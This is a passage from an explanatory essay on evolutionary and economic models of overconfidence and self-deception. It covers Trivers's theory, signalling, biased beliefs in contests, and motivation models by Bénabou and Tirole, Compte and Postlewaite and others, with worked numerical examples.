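Keeping the truth in the unconscious could reduce this harm if the truth still guides behaviour. A man might boast sincerely about his strength and yet find a reason to leave when a stronger man challenges him. But the more the truth influences what he does, the more his behaviour reveals it to others. If he never registered the truth, as in Mele's account, he can't reveal it, but it can't protect him from bad decisions either. The theory works best when listeners hear the claim long before the believer has to act on it, or when acting on it does little harm.

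Some critics conclude that the mind needs no deceived self. They compare the part that talks to others to a press secretary, who can defend a government more convincingly without knowing what it is really doing. The press secretary's ignorance does not mean that the government has deceived itself. This view is close to Trivers's description of the conscious mind as a social front, so the disagreement is partly about words. But the theory explains overconfident fighting only if the false belief also affects the decision to fight. If the uninformed part of the mind only talks, the person will boast but choose fights as carefully as someone with an accurate self-image.

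Some commentators on the 2011 article objected that people who simply overrate themselves are mistaken rather than self-deceived, unless they also have an accurate estimate somewhere in their minds. Others, more sympathetic to the theory, pointed out that most of the evidence concerned processes within one person and did not show that self-deceivers are better at deceiving others. Later experiments have tested this directly, and *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser* reports that overconfidence helps people make a persuasive case for themselves.

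Other critics accept that self-deception is common but deny that selection favoured it for its own sake. Van Leeuwen, in *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, argued that it is a by-product of other features of the mind. A spandrel is the roughly triangular space that inevitably forms between arches built side by side. Similarly, a mind that searches selectively and does not constantly reopen settled questions will sometimes protect a comforting falsehood. Both explanations are consistent with self-deception being common, but Trivers's theory predicts more specifically that people should deceive themselves most where it helps them convince others.

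### Overconfidence as a signal of ability

Even if sincere boasts are more convincing than lies, it is not clear why listeners should go on believing them. If most people sincerely overrate themselves, a sensible listener will discount their boasts. Dawson and de Meza regard this as the main gap in Trivers's theory. They propose that self-deception serves to inform others about one's ability, rather than to mislead them.

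In *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) apply the handicap principle of the biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi to self-belief. Under this principle, a peacock's large tail is a reliable sign of health because a weak bird could not survive with it. Dawson and de Meza argue that high self-belief is likewise less risky for able people. A novice driver with complete faith in their driving is likely to crash, much more so than a near-expert with the same faith. Able people also gain more from being thought able, because they can make better use of the opportunities this brings.

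A simplified version of this argument shows how everyone can be overconfident without anyone being fooled. Suppose a person has ability θ and believes it is θ + k. Others observe the belief and subtract the usual bias K. Each unit of perceived ability is worth w, and the bias causes decision errors that cost ck²/2. The person's payoff is

w(θ + k − K) − ck²/2,

which is highest when k = w/c. If everyone has this bias, then K is also w/c, and others judge each person's ability correctly.

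With w = 2 and c = 4, everyone overrates themselves by 0.5 and loses 0.5 through bad decisions. A person with an accurate self-image would avoid that loss but would lose 1 from being underestimated, because others would still subtract 0.5. In the University of Bath's statement about the research, *Why evolution made us overconfident*, de Meza says that others discount self-beliefs, so anyone who is not overconfident will be underestimated. To display a self-belief of 10, someone with an ability of 9 loses 2 through bad decisions, while someone with an ability of 5 loses 50.

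The theory also offers an explanation for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Loss aversion makes people cautious, so it reduces the harm that overconfidence does to their decisions. But if it removed all the harm, an inflated belief would provide no evidence of ability. Dawson and de Meza argue that this does not happen because people cannot adjust their caution precisely to every situation, and because they display their confidence but keep their caution to themselves.

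One level of caution cannot suit every situation, because its effect on the decision to fight depends on the value of the prize. Suppose that an agent overestimates its chance of winning by ten percentage points and gives losses one and a half times their real weight. When the prize is worth as much as the agent would lose in a defeat, this weighting raises the minimum chance of winning at which it will fight from 50 to 60 per cent, which exactly cancels the overestimate. When the prize is worth three times as much, the minimum rises only from 25 to about 33 per cent, so the agent still fights slightly too often.

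Dawson and de Meza conclude that people are better off with both biases than with neither, and that Daniel Kahneman's advice to get rid of both is therefore poorly founded. The simplified version does not guarantee this. If hidden caution halves c, the best bias doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the total loss from poor decisions rises from 0.5 to 1, because people inflate their self-beliefs further when mistakes are less harmful. People are better off only if the benefit of having others recognise their ability exceeds this loss.

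As evidence, Dawson and de Meza reanalysed data from several thousand people who had predicted their own test scores. After allowing for chance in both the predictions and the scores, they found that people with high expectations performed better and were more overconfident. Their theory predicts this if able people gain more from recognition. However, Li and colleagues' simulation also produced more overconfidence among strong players, because they won more of the fights they entered. The test data cannot show whether people became overconfident to signal their ability.

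The signalling theory still depends on part of Trivers's argument. If people could convincingly fake self-belief, they could appear very confident while privately judging themselves accurately, and so avoid the disadvantage that makes the signal credible. Listeners must therefore be able to tell real self-belief from an act, at least some of the time.

### The difference from Johnson and Fowler's model

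In Johnson and Fowler's model, an overconfident agent deceives only itself and benefits only by claiming more prizes. In Trivers's theory, the agent benefits from what others believe, and the bias normally harms the agent's own decisions.

The two explanations can work together. When prizes are valuable relative to the cost of fighting, bolder decisions may be beneficial in themselves, so a self-deceiver gains both from impressing others and from claiming more resources. When fights are very costly, selection favours underconfidence in Johnson and Fowler's model, but an inflated self-image could still be beneficial under Trivers's theory if it impressed others enough and rarely led to a fight.

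The two theories also make different predictions about when people should be overconfident. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence depends on the prize-to-cost ratio and on how poorly agents judge their rivals, whether or not anyone is watching. If Trivers is right, it should also depend on the audience. Some commentators on the 2011 article therefore expected self-deception to vary with the risk of detection, which depends on the status of the person being deceived and on how many people are listening.

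## Biased beliefs that change how rivals behave

In Trivers's theory, a false self-image is useful when it misleads other people. It can also be useful when they know it is false. Suppose a fisherman overestimates how much his nets will catch and puts out too many. A neighbour on the same lake who expects this has good reason to put out fewer, because each extra net will now catch little. The fisherman ends up with the larger share, even though the neighbour is right about both him and the lake.

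Economists study such cases with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which agents choose what to do in each encounter based on their own beliefs or preferences, however distorted. Over a much longer time, those beliefs and preferences spread or die out according to the material payoffs they bring. In the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, an animal inherits the behaviour itself.

### A contest over a shared resource

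Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, used this approach to study overconfidence. In their main example, two agents put efforts x and y into a shared resource, and the first agent's material payoff is

x(θ − x − by).

The second agent's payoff is the same with x and y swapped. Here θ is the return on the first unit of effort. An agent's own effort lowers its return per unit. Its rival's effort also lowers that return if b is positive, raises it if b is negative, and has no effect on it if b is zero.

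An agent with bias τ believes that θ is θ + τ. An optimist, whose τ is positive, overestimates what its effort will bring, rather than its strength in a fight. It maximises x(θ + τ − x − by), so it chooses

x = (θ + τ − by)/2.

Now suppose that its rival is unbiased and responds to what the optimist does, so that y = (θ − bx)/2. Solving the two equations gives

x = θ/(2 + b) + 2τ/(4 − b²)

y = θ/(2 + b) − bτ/(4 − b²).

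Write x₀ for θ/(2 + b), the effort that each of two unbiased agents would make. The optimist's material payoff is then

x₀² + b²x₀τ/(4 − b²) − 2(2 − b²)τ²/(4 − b²)².

The first term is what it would earn without the bias. The second is a gain for any positive τ, as long as b is not zero. The third is a loss proportional to the square of τ, so halving the bias halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. The gain therefore exceeds the loss whenever the bias is small enough.

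This is because an unbiased agent already makes the best effort against its rival, so a slight departure barely lowers its payoff. But the rival's response is proportional to the bias. The rival cuts back if b is positive, which leaves more for the optimist, and works harder if b is negative, which also benefits the optimist.

To find the stable bias, note that the agent's choice of x implies θ − by = 2x − τ, so its material payoff equals x(x − τ). Raising τ by one unit raises x by 2/(4 − b²), and the payoff is highest when τ = b²x/2. If both agents have this bias, x is (θ + τ)/(2 + b), which gives

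τ = b²θ/(4 + 2b − b²).

Heifetz and colleagues proved that, for b between −1 and 1, a population that starts with a wide enough range of biases converges to this bias. All other types die out, including those with accurate beliefs.

For example, let θ be 10 and b be 1, which is at the edge of that range but gives the same formula. The stable bias is then 2, and the agent named on the left receives the following payoffs.

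| | Against an unbiased rival | Against a rival with bias 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased agent** | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| **Agent with bias 2** | 12.4 | 8.0 |

A lone optimist raises its effort from 3.33 to 4.67, and its unbiased rival lowers its own from 3.33 to 2.67. This is another prisoner's dilemma, since the bias raises an agent's payoff against either type of rival, but two optimists earn less than two unbiased agents. If both limited their efforts to 2.5, they would earn 12.5 each.

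When b is negative, optimism benefits both agents, because each gains from the other's extra effort. With b at −0.5, the stable bias is about 0.9, and it raises each agent's payoff from 44.4 to 46.3.

The rival can respond to the optimist's effort without knowing what the optimist believes. Suppose both agents start with an effort of 3.33 and take turns adjusting to each other's last effort. The optimist goes up to 4.33, the rival drops to 2.83, the optimist goes up to 4.58, and they soon settle at 4.67 and 2.67. The optimist expects a payoff of 21.8 but gets 12.4, and it would lose its advantage if it corrected its estimate of θ after such results.

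### Why some distortion almost always pays

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) extended this reasoning to any family of distortions that runs from negative through zero to positive, such as pessimism to optimism or spite to altruism. For almost every game in a broad class and almost every such family, some non-zero distortion earns more than accuracy does against an unbiased rival. Selection in these cases therefore never leads to a population in which everyone pursues their real payoff. Here, "almost every" means that exceptions exist but are as rare as drawing one exact number at random from a continuous range.

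The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- Agents choose from a continuous range of actions, and payoffs change smoothly with those actions.
- They reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and nobody is at the limit of what they can do.
- Each agent responds to the other's actual bias.
- Types that earn more become more common, and every degree of bias is present at the start.

The first two exclude many contests with all-or-nothing choices. A slight bias may not change whether an agent fights or retreats, and then the rival has nothing to respond to.

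The theorem also leaves open which distortion will spread, because that depends on how rivals respond. Selection favours a bias towards aggression if it leads rivals to back off, but a bias towards caution if aggression provokes them into fighting harder. The distortion can also be in an agent's preferences rather than its beliefs. In the shared-resource contest, Heifetz and colleagues also let agents differ in how much they cared about their rival's payoff. When b was positive but below 0.4, the population became mildly spiteful, which made agents work harder, much as optimism does. Each agent acted as though it lost b/(2 + b) for every unit its rival gained.

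The result also depends on which types can arise. An agent that always makes an effort of 5 earns 12.5 against an unbiased rival without holding any belief. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reports that when complicated strategies carry a fitness penalty, selection in a single game favours a fixed action of this kind. It argues that distorted preferences can still evolve when agents need one strategy for many games.

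Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed all possible preferences and found that, when agents can see each other's type, only efficient outcomes can be stable. So an outcome in which two optimists earn 8 each when they could earn 12.5 would not be stable. A new type could earn more than the optimists by behaving like them towards everyone else but holding back when it met its own kind.

### When rivals cannot see the bias

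If the bias is hidden, a rival can respond only to the average effort in the population, ȳ. The best effort against that average is (θ − bȳ)/2. A biased agent adds τ/2 to this, and its payoff is

((θ − bȳ)/2)² − τ²/4.

The bias therefore costs τ²/4, whatever the other agents believe. In the example, a hidden optimist with bias 2 earns 10.1 among unbiased agents, who earn 11.1. An unbiased agent among hidden optimists earns 9, while they earn 8. Accurate agents do better in both cases and take over. (The bias in Johnson and Fowler's model is hidden too, but it pays there because it corrects a claiming rule that ignores the stakes.)

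This result also holds widely. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when types are unobservable, agents who pursue their own material payoff are stable against small invasions in essentially any standard setting, and in many settings they take over from any starting point. The results require the population to interact in many separate subgroups, so that a rare type seldom meets its own kind. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion about unobserved preferences.

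Overconfidence can do even worse when nobody reacts to it and survival depends only on being right. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) reports a simulation of agents who estimate which of two events will happen and drop out more often if their estimates are poor. Overconfident agents trusted new evidence more when it agreed with what they already believed, while underconfident agents trusted it more when it disagreed. Underconfident agents survived better unless the event was highly predictable.

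Most real cases lie somewhere between full visibility and none. If a fraction ρ of encounters take place with the biases hidden, Heifetz and colleagues found that the stable bias is

2(1 − ρ)b²θ/(8 + 4b − 2b² − ρb³).

In the example, it falls from 2 when rivals always see the bias to about 1.05 when they see it half the time, 0.22 when they see it one time in ten, and zero only when they never see it. The same formula applies if agents spend a fraction ρ of their time working alone, because a bias is equally useless when rivals don't see it and when there is no rival to influence.

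Biased beliefs can remain advantageous even when rivals observe them imperfectly. In a version of the contest where each agent sees its rival's bias with a random error of limited size, the population still does not become unbiased.

As in Dawson and de Meza's signalling theory, a display of confidence can influence others only if it is hard to fake. Heifetz and colleagues therefore let agents display a bias m that differs from their real bias τ, which lowers their payoff by c(m − τ)². When c is 1 in the example, agents end up overestimating θ by about 1.6 and displaying a bias of about 2.0. Both figures approach 2 as c rises and pretending gets harder. Agents in Li and colleagues' simulation also displayed more confidence than they had. Experiments can test whether real rivals respond to displays of confidence.

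### False beliefs about the rival

An agent can gain the same advantage from a mistake about its rival. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies agents who misjudge what their opponents will do. Each agent chooses the best action given its distorted belief. The beliefs are in equilibrium if neither agent could expect a higher material payoff from a different distortion, given how its opponent would respond.

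Their example of two competing firms is equivalent to the shared-resource contest with b equal to 1. Two accurate firms are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by becoming convinced that the other will produce nothing. When θ is 10, the convinced firm produces 5, its rival cuts back to 2.5, and the convinced firm earns 12.5 instead of 11.1. An optimist who overestimated θ by 2.5 would behave the same way.

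Heller and Winter found that the direction of the stable distortion depends on how each side reacts to the other. When both sides react in the same direction, agents expect their opponents to be more generous than they really are. In a Hawk–Dove contest, this means expecting a rival to yield more readily than it will. But in some contests between unequal opponents, one side responds to greater effort by trying harder and the other by giving up. In those contests the stable distortion is pessimistic, so each agent expects its opponent to be tougher than it really is.

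Every game also has an equilibrium between one stubborn agent and one accurate agent. In the example, the stubborn firm always produces 5, and the accurate firm produces 2.5 and earns 6.25. The accurate firm cannot earn more by adopting a bias of its own, because a visible bias helps only against an opponent who adjusts to it, and the stubborn firm does not.

This works only if agents hold on to their false beliefs. Heller and Winter suggest that people may do so because they follow slanted news, have a strong ideology, or are narcissistic or naive. These traits also help others to recognise the bias.

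### Biases that survive learning

Some false beliefs can survive even when agents learn from their results. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020), each agent has a model of the world with some values left open. The agent chooses the values that best fit its experience, but it never questions the model itself.

Suppose the return per unit of effort in the shared-resource contest is θ − r(x + y), plus random noise, with true values θ = 10 and r = 1. Most agents know r and work out θ from the returns they see. A newcomer wrongly believes that r is 0.5, half the rate at which effort actually lowers returns. Against an accurate rival, the newcomer settles at an effort of 5 and the rival at 2.5, and the average return is 2.5 per unit. The newcomer concludes that θ must be 6.25, since 6.25 − 0.5 × 7.5 = 2.5. Given those beliefs, an effort of 5 maximizes its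 expected payoff. It earns 12.5 on average, as it expects, so it cannot detect its mistake from the returns it sees.

This kind of bias also adapts to the true value of θ. The newcomer always makes an effort of θ/2 and earns θ²/8, whereas two accurate agents earn θ²/9 each. An agent that always believes θ is 12 does well when θ is 10. But if θ is 3, it drives its rival out, makes an effort of 6 and loses 18, while two accurate agents would earn 1 each.

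He and Libgober proved a general version of this. If agents face several different games and no single commitment works well in all of them, there are conditions under which an agent that learns within a false model can invade an accurate population, but no agent with a fixed false belief can. The most successful invader has an illusion of control: it believes the outcome depends only on its own action. In the contest, it would believe that an effort of x always brings a return of (10 − x)/2 per unit. This belief misdescribes the contest but correctly predicts the return once an accurate rival has adjusted.

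By contrast, an agent that merely considers more possibilities than the others, including the true one, can learn the truth and then has no advantage. If agents cannot recognise each other's type, an agent with a false model cannot do strictly better than one with an accurate model in a single game where everyone correctly anticipates what others will do.

Learning also makes the success of a bias depend on how common it is. Biased agents learn almost entirely from encounters with accurate agents when they are rare, but mostly from each other when they are common, which may lead them to more profitable beliefs. He and Libgober showed that a biased type can earn less than accurate agents against every kind of opponent while it is rare, but more on average once it is dominant. This could not happen with fixed beliefs, because a type that did worse against every opponent would also do worse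 against any mixture of them. Such a bias could not spread from a few individuals, but it could persist where it was already widespread.

### Contests decided by shares of effort

In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, an agent's chance of winning a prize is its share of the total effort. Two firms that lobby for the same contract are a typical example. If the prize is worth v, an agent that makes an effort of x against a rival's y has a material payoff of

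vx/(x + y) − x.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, modelled an overconfident agent as overestimating the effect of its own effort by a factor λ greater than 1. If it makes effort x and its rival makes effort y, it believes its chance of winning is λx/(λx + y). They found that between two otherwise equal agents, the more overconfident one makes less effort, and that an increase in either agent's overconfidence reduces the effort of both.

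This happens because more effort seems most worthwhile when the outcome is in doubt. Two equal agents start with even chances, so one that becomes more confident thinks it is ahead and can relax. Suppose the prize is worth 100. Two unbiased agents each spend 25 and earn 25 on average. If one of them believes its effort counts double, it spends 22.8 and its rival spends slightly under 25. The overconfident agent's payoff falls to 24.95, while its rival's rises to 27.3.

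The loss is small, but because of it selection would not favour slight overconfidence here, even though the rival sees the bias and responds to it. The contest is one of the rare exceptions to the survival theorem. When two equal agents make the same effort, a slight change by one does not alter the other's best effort, so the bias brings no indirect gain. In *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*, Lien, Zhao and Zheng also found that a biased agent never makes more effort than an unbiased rival, and that the bias always harms an organiser who runs the contest to encourage effort.

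If the rival is biased too, moderate confidence can be an advantage. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, found that an agent with low or high confidence puts in less effort than its rival, while one with intermediate confidence puts in more. For example, if the rival thinks its effort counts four times as much as it does, an agent works harder than the rival when it thinks its own effort counts between a quarter and four times as much as it does.

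With more than two agents, overconfidence can raise effort above the level rational agents would choose. In a contest among three equals, each has only a one-in-three chance, so greater confidence at first makes a bigger effort seem worthwhile. For a prize of 100, three unbiased agents spend 22.2 each and earn 11.1. If one of them believes its effort counts double, it spends 24.9, the other two cut back slightly, and it earns 11.6 while they earn 10.1. With only two agents, the same bias is a slight handicap. People may also choose their contests according to their confidence. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), a later version of the first paper, cites experiments in which overconfident participants tended to choose more competitive settings.

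The rules for choosing the winner also matter. *Are Overconfident Players More Likely to Win Tournaments and Contests?* (Santos-Pinto, 2021) compares Tullock contests with tournaments, where the best performer wins the prize and performance depends on both effort and luck. In tournaments where agents respond consistently to each other's effort, an overconfident agent is more likely to beat an otherwise identical rational rival if its confidence makes extra effort seem more worthwhile, and more likely to lose if its confidence makes extra effort seem less necessary.

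## Overconfidence as a source of effort and persistence

A false self-image may also help someone who has no rival to beat or audience to convince. A student who overrates her chances in an exam may keep revising when a more realistic student would give up, and may pass because of it. Economists have modelled several versions of this idea.

### Giving up too soon

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) starts from people's tendency to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and has a true chance of 0.5 of bringing a prize worth 10 units of effort, and a person multiplies everything in the future by 0.6. A week ahead, the discount shrinks the effort and the prize equally, so the person compares an expected prize of 5 with an effort of 4 and plans to do the task. When the moment comes, the effort is immediate and the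 discount shrinks only the prize. The expected prize now feels like 3, which is less than the effort of 4, so the person drops the task.

A person who believes the chance of success is p attempts the task only if 0.6 × 10p is more than 4, so p must exceed two thirds. Someone who wrongly believes the chance is 0.7 therefore attempts it and gains 1 on average, while an accurate person does not attempt it and gains nothing.

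Overconfidence helps only when the true chance of success is between 0.4 and two thirds. The task is worth doing whenever that chance is above 0.4, but an impatient person with accurate beliefs does it only above two thirds, so an inflated belief can offset the impatience. Below 0.4, overconfidence does harm. Someone with a true chance of 0.3 who believes it is 0.7 puts in effort worth 4 for an expected prize of 3. If people took their beliefs at face value, the ideal belief in Bénabou and Tirole's model would be the true chance divided by the discount, or about 0.83 for a true chance of 0.5.

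People who depend on confidence in this way also have a reason to avoid learning how able they are. In some experiments, people with fragile self-confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people do this because failing under such a handicap reveals little about their ability.

### How selective memory sustains confidence

In this model, people cannot choose what to believe, but they can make bad news easier to forget, for example by dwelling on praise, avoiding reminders of a failure or finding reasons to dismiss a critic. Because they know they do this, they don't fully trust their memory when it contains no failures.

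Suppose that half the people facing the same task are able, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are less able, with a 0.5 chance. Only the less able receive bad news about themselves. If people always remember bad news, the able do the task and gain 5 on average, while the less able give up and gain nothing, so the average gain is 2.5. If people always forget bad news, and know that they do, they can't infer their ability from having no memory of it. Everyone therefore estimates their chance of success at the population average of 0.7, which is just high enough for them to do the task. The able still gain 5 on average, the less able gain 1, and the overall average rises to 3.

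Forgetting bad news backfires if only 30 per cent of people are able. The average chance is then 0.62, so people who always forget bad news give up even when they are able, and gain nothing. People who remember it would gain 1.5 on average. Bénabou and Tirole compare this self-doubt to that of a child who can never be sure of having really done well because their parents praise everything.

People can also get stuck in the habit of forgetting their failures. The more failures they forget, the less they trust their good memories, so forgetting one more is less likely to make them overconfident. For people with intermediate levels of impatience, complete honesty and systematic denial can therefore both be self-sustaining, even if denial leaves them worse off. Bénabou and Tirole found that denial benefits people on average if tasks rarely require enough effort for self-doubt to put them off.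 If the effort a task requires is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range that includes prohibitive amounts, honesty is always better.

This mechanism does not make a population overconfident on average. When 30 per cent are able and everyone forgets bad news, 70 per cent of people overestimate their chance by 0.12 and 30 per cent underestimate it by 0.28, so the errors average to zero. An average bias appears only if people underestimate how much they forget. Bénabou and Tirole also doubted that evolution had given humans a fixed optimistic bias, because confidence varies over time and between tasks, and many people underrate themselves.

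Their theory also predicts modesty in some situations. If a student only needs to pass, believing that she is capable may tempt her to work less, much as the more confident agent reduces effort in a two-player Tullock contest. She then has a reason to play down her past successes to herself. This prediction can be used to test the theory, since people who inflate their self-image to impress others or to feel good would have no reason to play down their successes.

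### Confidence that improves performance

In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, Compte and Postlewaite (2004) model people who perform better when they feel confident, because anxiety makes hands shake and thoughts wander. They don't assume that people are impatient. A lawyer, for example, argues less convincingly when she doubts herself. Her confidence depends on the share of past cases she remembers winning, and she dismisses some of her defeats as flukes and forgets them.

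Let ρ be her true rate of success and γ the share of defeats she forgets. In the long run, she remembers a success rate of

φ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − γ)(1 − ρ)).

Suppose that winning a case is worth 1 and her true chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.2φ. She can instead do other work, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She takes the case if she thinks her chance of winning is higher than that value.

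| Share of defeats forgotten | Success rate she remembers | True success rate | Average gain over other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.125 |
| Three in seven | 67% | 53% | 0.133 |
| All | 100% | 60% | 0.100 |

She does best here by forgetting three of every seven defeats. She gains about 0.017 by performing better in cases she would have taken anyway, and loses about 0.008 by taking extra cases, most of which are worth less to her than the other work. If she forgets every defeat, she takes every case, and loses more from the bad choices than she gains from performing better.

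Compte and Postlewaite proved that some bias is better than none in the long run whenever confidence improves performance. As in Heifetz and colleagues' model, a slight bias does very little harm, here because it changes only decisions between nearly equal options. The improvement in performance is broader. A lawyer, for example, performs better in every case she takes. Because this benefit comes from her own performance rather than a rival's reaction, it doesn't matter whether anyone else can see the bias.

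The bias is easier to keep up when results are ambiguous. A lecturer who faces a silent audience can go on believing the talk went well, but someone who sets a watch ahead to avoid being late soon learns to subtract the extra minutes.

### Experiments on confidence, mood and effort

Compte and Postlewaite cite experiments in which researchers changed people's state of mind and measured how they performed. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and white students difficult verbal problems from a graduate admissions test. The Black students did worse when the researchers described the problems as a test of the individual than as a study of how people solve problems. In a similar experiment, white men who were good at mathematics scored lower after hearing of a stereotype that Asian students outperform them. Later attempts to reproduce these effects have often found smaller ones or none.

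Other experiments changed people's mood. Ellis and colleagues had people read aloud either 25 neutral statements or 25 gloomy ones, and the gloomy group was worse at spotting contradictions in a text. In a Dutch experiment, one group watched nine minutes of film showing the Netherlands winning the 1988 European football championship and scenes with a puppy. They then reacted faster than a group who had watched a film of an execution. Seven of the twenty people shown the execution film had stopped it about halfway through.

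This is weak evidence for the models. The researchers measured scores and reaction times, which may change without any change in effort. Most of them also altered people's mood rather than their opinion of their own ability. The finding that distress harms performance does not imply that an inflated self-image improves it.

The evidence about persistence comes from comparing people who already differ in self-esteem. According to a 1995 review that Bénabou and Tirole quote, people with high self-esteem do better after an initial failure and are more likely to persevere, but they may also keep working on problems that have no solution. Both findings fit the trade-off in Bénabou and Tirole's model. However, people with high self-esteem may also be more able, which would give them good reason to persevere. To separate the effect of confidence from that of ability, researchers have to raise people's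 confidence without changing their ability and measure how long or how hard those people work.

### The pleasure of hope

Optimism may also be worth having because it is pleasant. Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes but make worse decisions because they act on their hopes. The best belief balances the pleasure against the harm from worse decisions. In ordinary cases it is somewhat optimistic, because a slight exaggeration clearly adds pleasure and hardly affects decisions. It should be most optimistic when mistakes do little harm, as with a lottery ticket that costs little and lets its owner dream of being rich.

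Suppose an agent faces the lawyer's choices with a true chance of success of 0.5 that confidence does not affect. If it values an anticipated gain one fifth as much as a real one, its best belief is 0.625. It is then happier than an accurate agent because it anticipates an average gain of 0.195 instead of 0.125, but its real gain falls from 0.125 to 0.117.

The pleasure is a reason to hold the belief, but selection does not favour the belief for that alone, because pleasure is not a material payoff. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that any change in behaviour caused by the bias makes outcomes worse. They give three reasons why optimists might survive anyway. First, their optimists are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because they become more realistic when mistakes would do more harm. This limits the damage but adds no benefit. Second, many economic environments reward risk-taking,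 which could favour optimists whether or not they enjoy their optimism. Third, happiness is linked to better health, so a pleasant belief could be materially useful if optimism causes the better health and the benefit exceeds the harm from bad decisions.

Bénabou and Tirole also mention the possibility that evolution gave people a taste for a good self-image because overconfident people explore, forage and fight in ways that benefit the species. This explanation has the same weakness as the old claim that animals show restraint in fights for the good of the species: a trait that benefits the species at its bearer's expense tends to become rarer as alternatives spread within the population.

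### Searching for longer

Optimism can also improve results by less than the cost of achieving them. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models entrepreneurs who search for a good project. The value of an entrepreneur's current project moves up and down at random, and searching costs c per unit of time. An entrepreneur who stops can use the best version found so far. The value has no actual tendency to rise, but each entrepreneur believes that her own project improves at an average rate of μ. She knows that the others believe the same about their projects, and thinks they are wrong.

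Since she can always fall back on her best version, a low current value is not in itself a reason to stop. What matters is how far the project has fallen below that best, because it has to recover all the lost ground before it can produce anything better. She therefore stops once the gap reaches a certain size. If she doesn't care how she ranks against others, that size is

d = σ² ln(c/(c − μ)) / (2μ),

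where σ measures how much the value fluctuates. For an unbiased entrepreneur, d is σ²/(2c). With σ and c both equal to 1, an unbiased entrepreneur stops after a fall of 0.5. One who believes that μ is 0.5 waits for a fall of 0.69. If the best version was worth 3 and the current one is worth 2.4, the optimist is still searching and the unbiased entrepreneur has stopped.

| | Unbiased | Optimist (μ = 0.5) |
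|---|---|---|
| Average value of best discovery | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average cost of search | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Average net gain | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Chance of a discovery worth at least 2 | 1.8% | 5.6% |

Howes and colleagues proved that more optimistic populations make discoveries that are better on average and vary more in value, even when entrepreneurs care about their rank. But these results leave out the cost of searching. An unbiased entrepreneur already stops searching at the point that gives her the highest average net gain, so optimism can only reduce that gain. Selection on average payoffs would therefore remove the optimists. However, the optimist in the table is three times as likely to make a very valuable discovery, so optimists could still spread if only the most successful entrepreneurs attract imitators, as in van Veelen and Nowak's roulette example.

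Howes and colleagues also compared a sample of 46 countries. Those with one standard deviation more entrepreneurship had income inequality about 0.6 standard deviations higher on the Gini index. Entrepreneurship was also more common where more people said they had the ability to start a business, with a coefficient of 0.56, whereas willingness to take risks had a coefficient of only 0.06. These correlations do not show that people's belief in their ability is false. People may be confident because they have already run a business, or because starting one is easier where they live.

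### Mending the flaw instead

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a false belief is useful only because people are too impatient. Without that impatience, someone with accurate beliefs would do the task when the true chance of success was 0.5 and still avoid it when it was 0.3. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, objects on these grounds to the idea that optimism evolved to motivate people, arguing that selection could instead have given them realistic expectations and made them readier to act.

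Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer could also do better without the false belief. She gains 0.133 per case at her best level of bias, but would gain 0.142 if she felt just as confident in court and chose cases according to her true chance of winning. Compte and Postlewaite accept that only the confidence is useful in itself, but reply that it may be hard to separate from overestimating her chances, because a lawyer who thinks carefully about her real chances may remember defeats she had forgotten and lose confidence.

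A flaw can also persist because removing it alone would make things worse. Compte and Postlewaite describe a model by Michael Waldman (1994) in which people inherit two traits, a dislike of effort and overconfidence. The numbers of offspring below are invented to illustrate the model.

| | Accurate | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **No dislike of effort** | 10 | 8 |
| **Dislikes effort** | 7 | 9 |

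If everyone dislikes effort and is overconfident, a mutant that loses only the dislike of effort works too hard and has 8 offspring instead of the usual 9. One that loses only the overconfidence works too little and has 7. A mutant that lost both would have 10, but it would have to mate with ordinary members of the population. If each trait is equally likely to come from either parent, only a quarter of its offspring would inherit both changes. The combination of overconfidence and dislike of effort is therefore evolutionarily stable, even though individuals with neither trait would have more offspring.

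This trap is easier to escape if the traits can change gradually. An inflated self-image probably causes mistakes in other decisions too, so selection would favor a bias too small to fully offset the dislike of effort, and people would still work slightly too little. A slightly weaker dislike of effort would then be an advantage. Once that had spread, a slightly smaller bias would also be an advantage. Small steps like these could eventually remove both the bias and the dislike of effort.

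Employers may be in a similar position if they can choose how confident their staff are but cannot change what their staff want. In Espitia's *Confidence and Organizations* (2026), a chief executive appoints a manager to set a subordinate's reward. The manager sees private evidence of the subordinate's performance but is reluctant to give low rewards. An overprecise manager responds more strongly to signs of poor work, and Espitia found that the executive prefers such a manager to a well-calibrated one. In a simple version of the model, this holds even if the executive can pay the manager for particular decisions, as long as the two do not disagree too much on average.

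Which bias is useful depends on the manager's flaw. Espitia's other example is a safety manager at a nuclear plant who takes high risks seriously but does too little about low ones. The director prefers an underconfident manager for this job, because such a manager reacts less to reassuring evidence. In both examples, a well-calibrated manager who shared the employer's aims would be better still.

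## Can an accurate agent do as well by changing when it fights?

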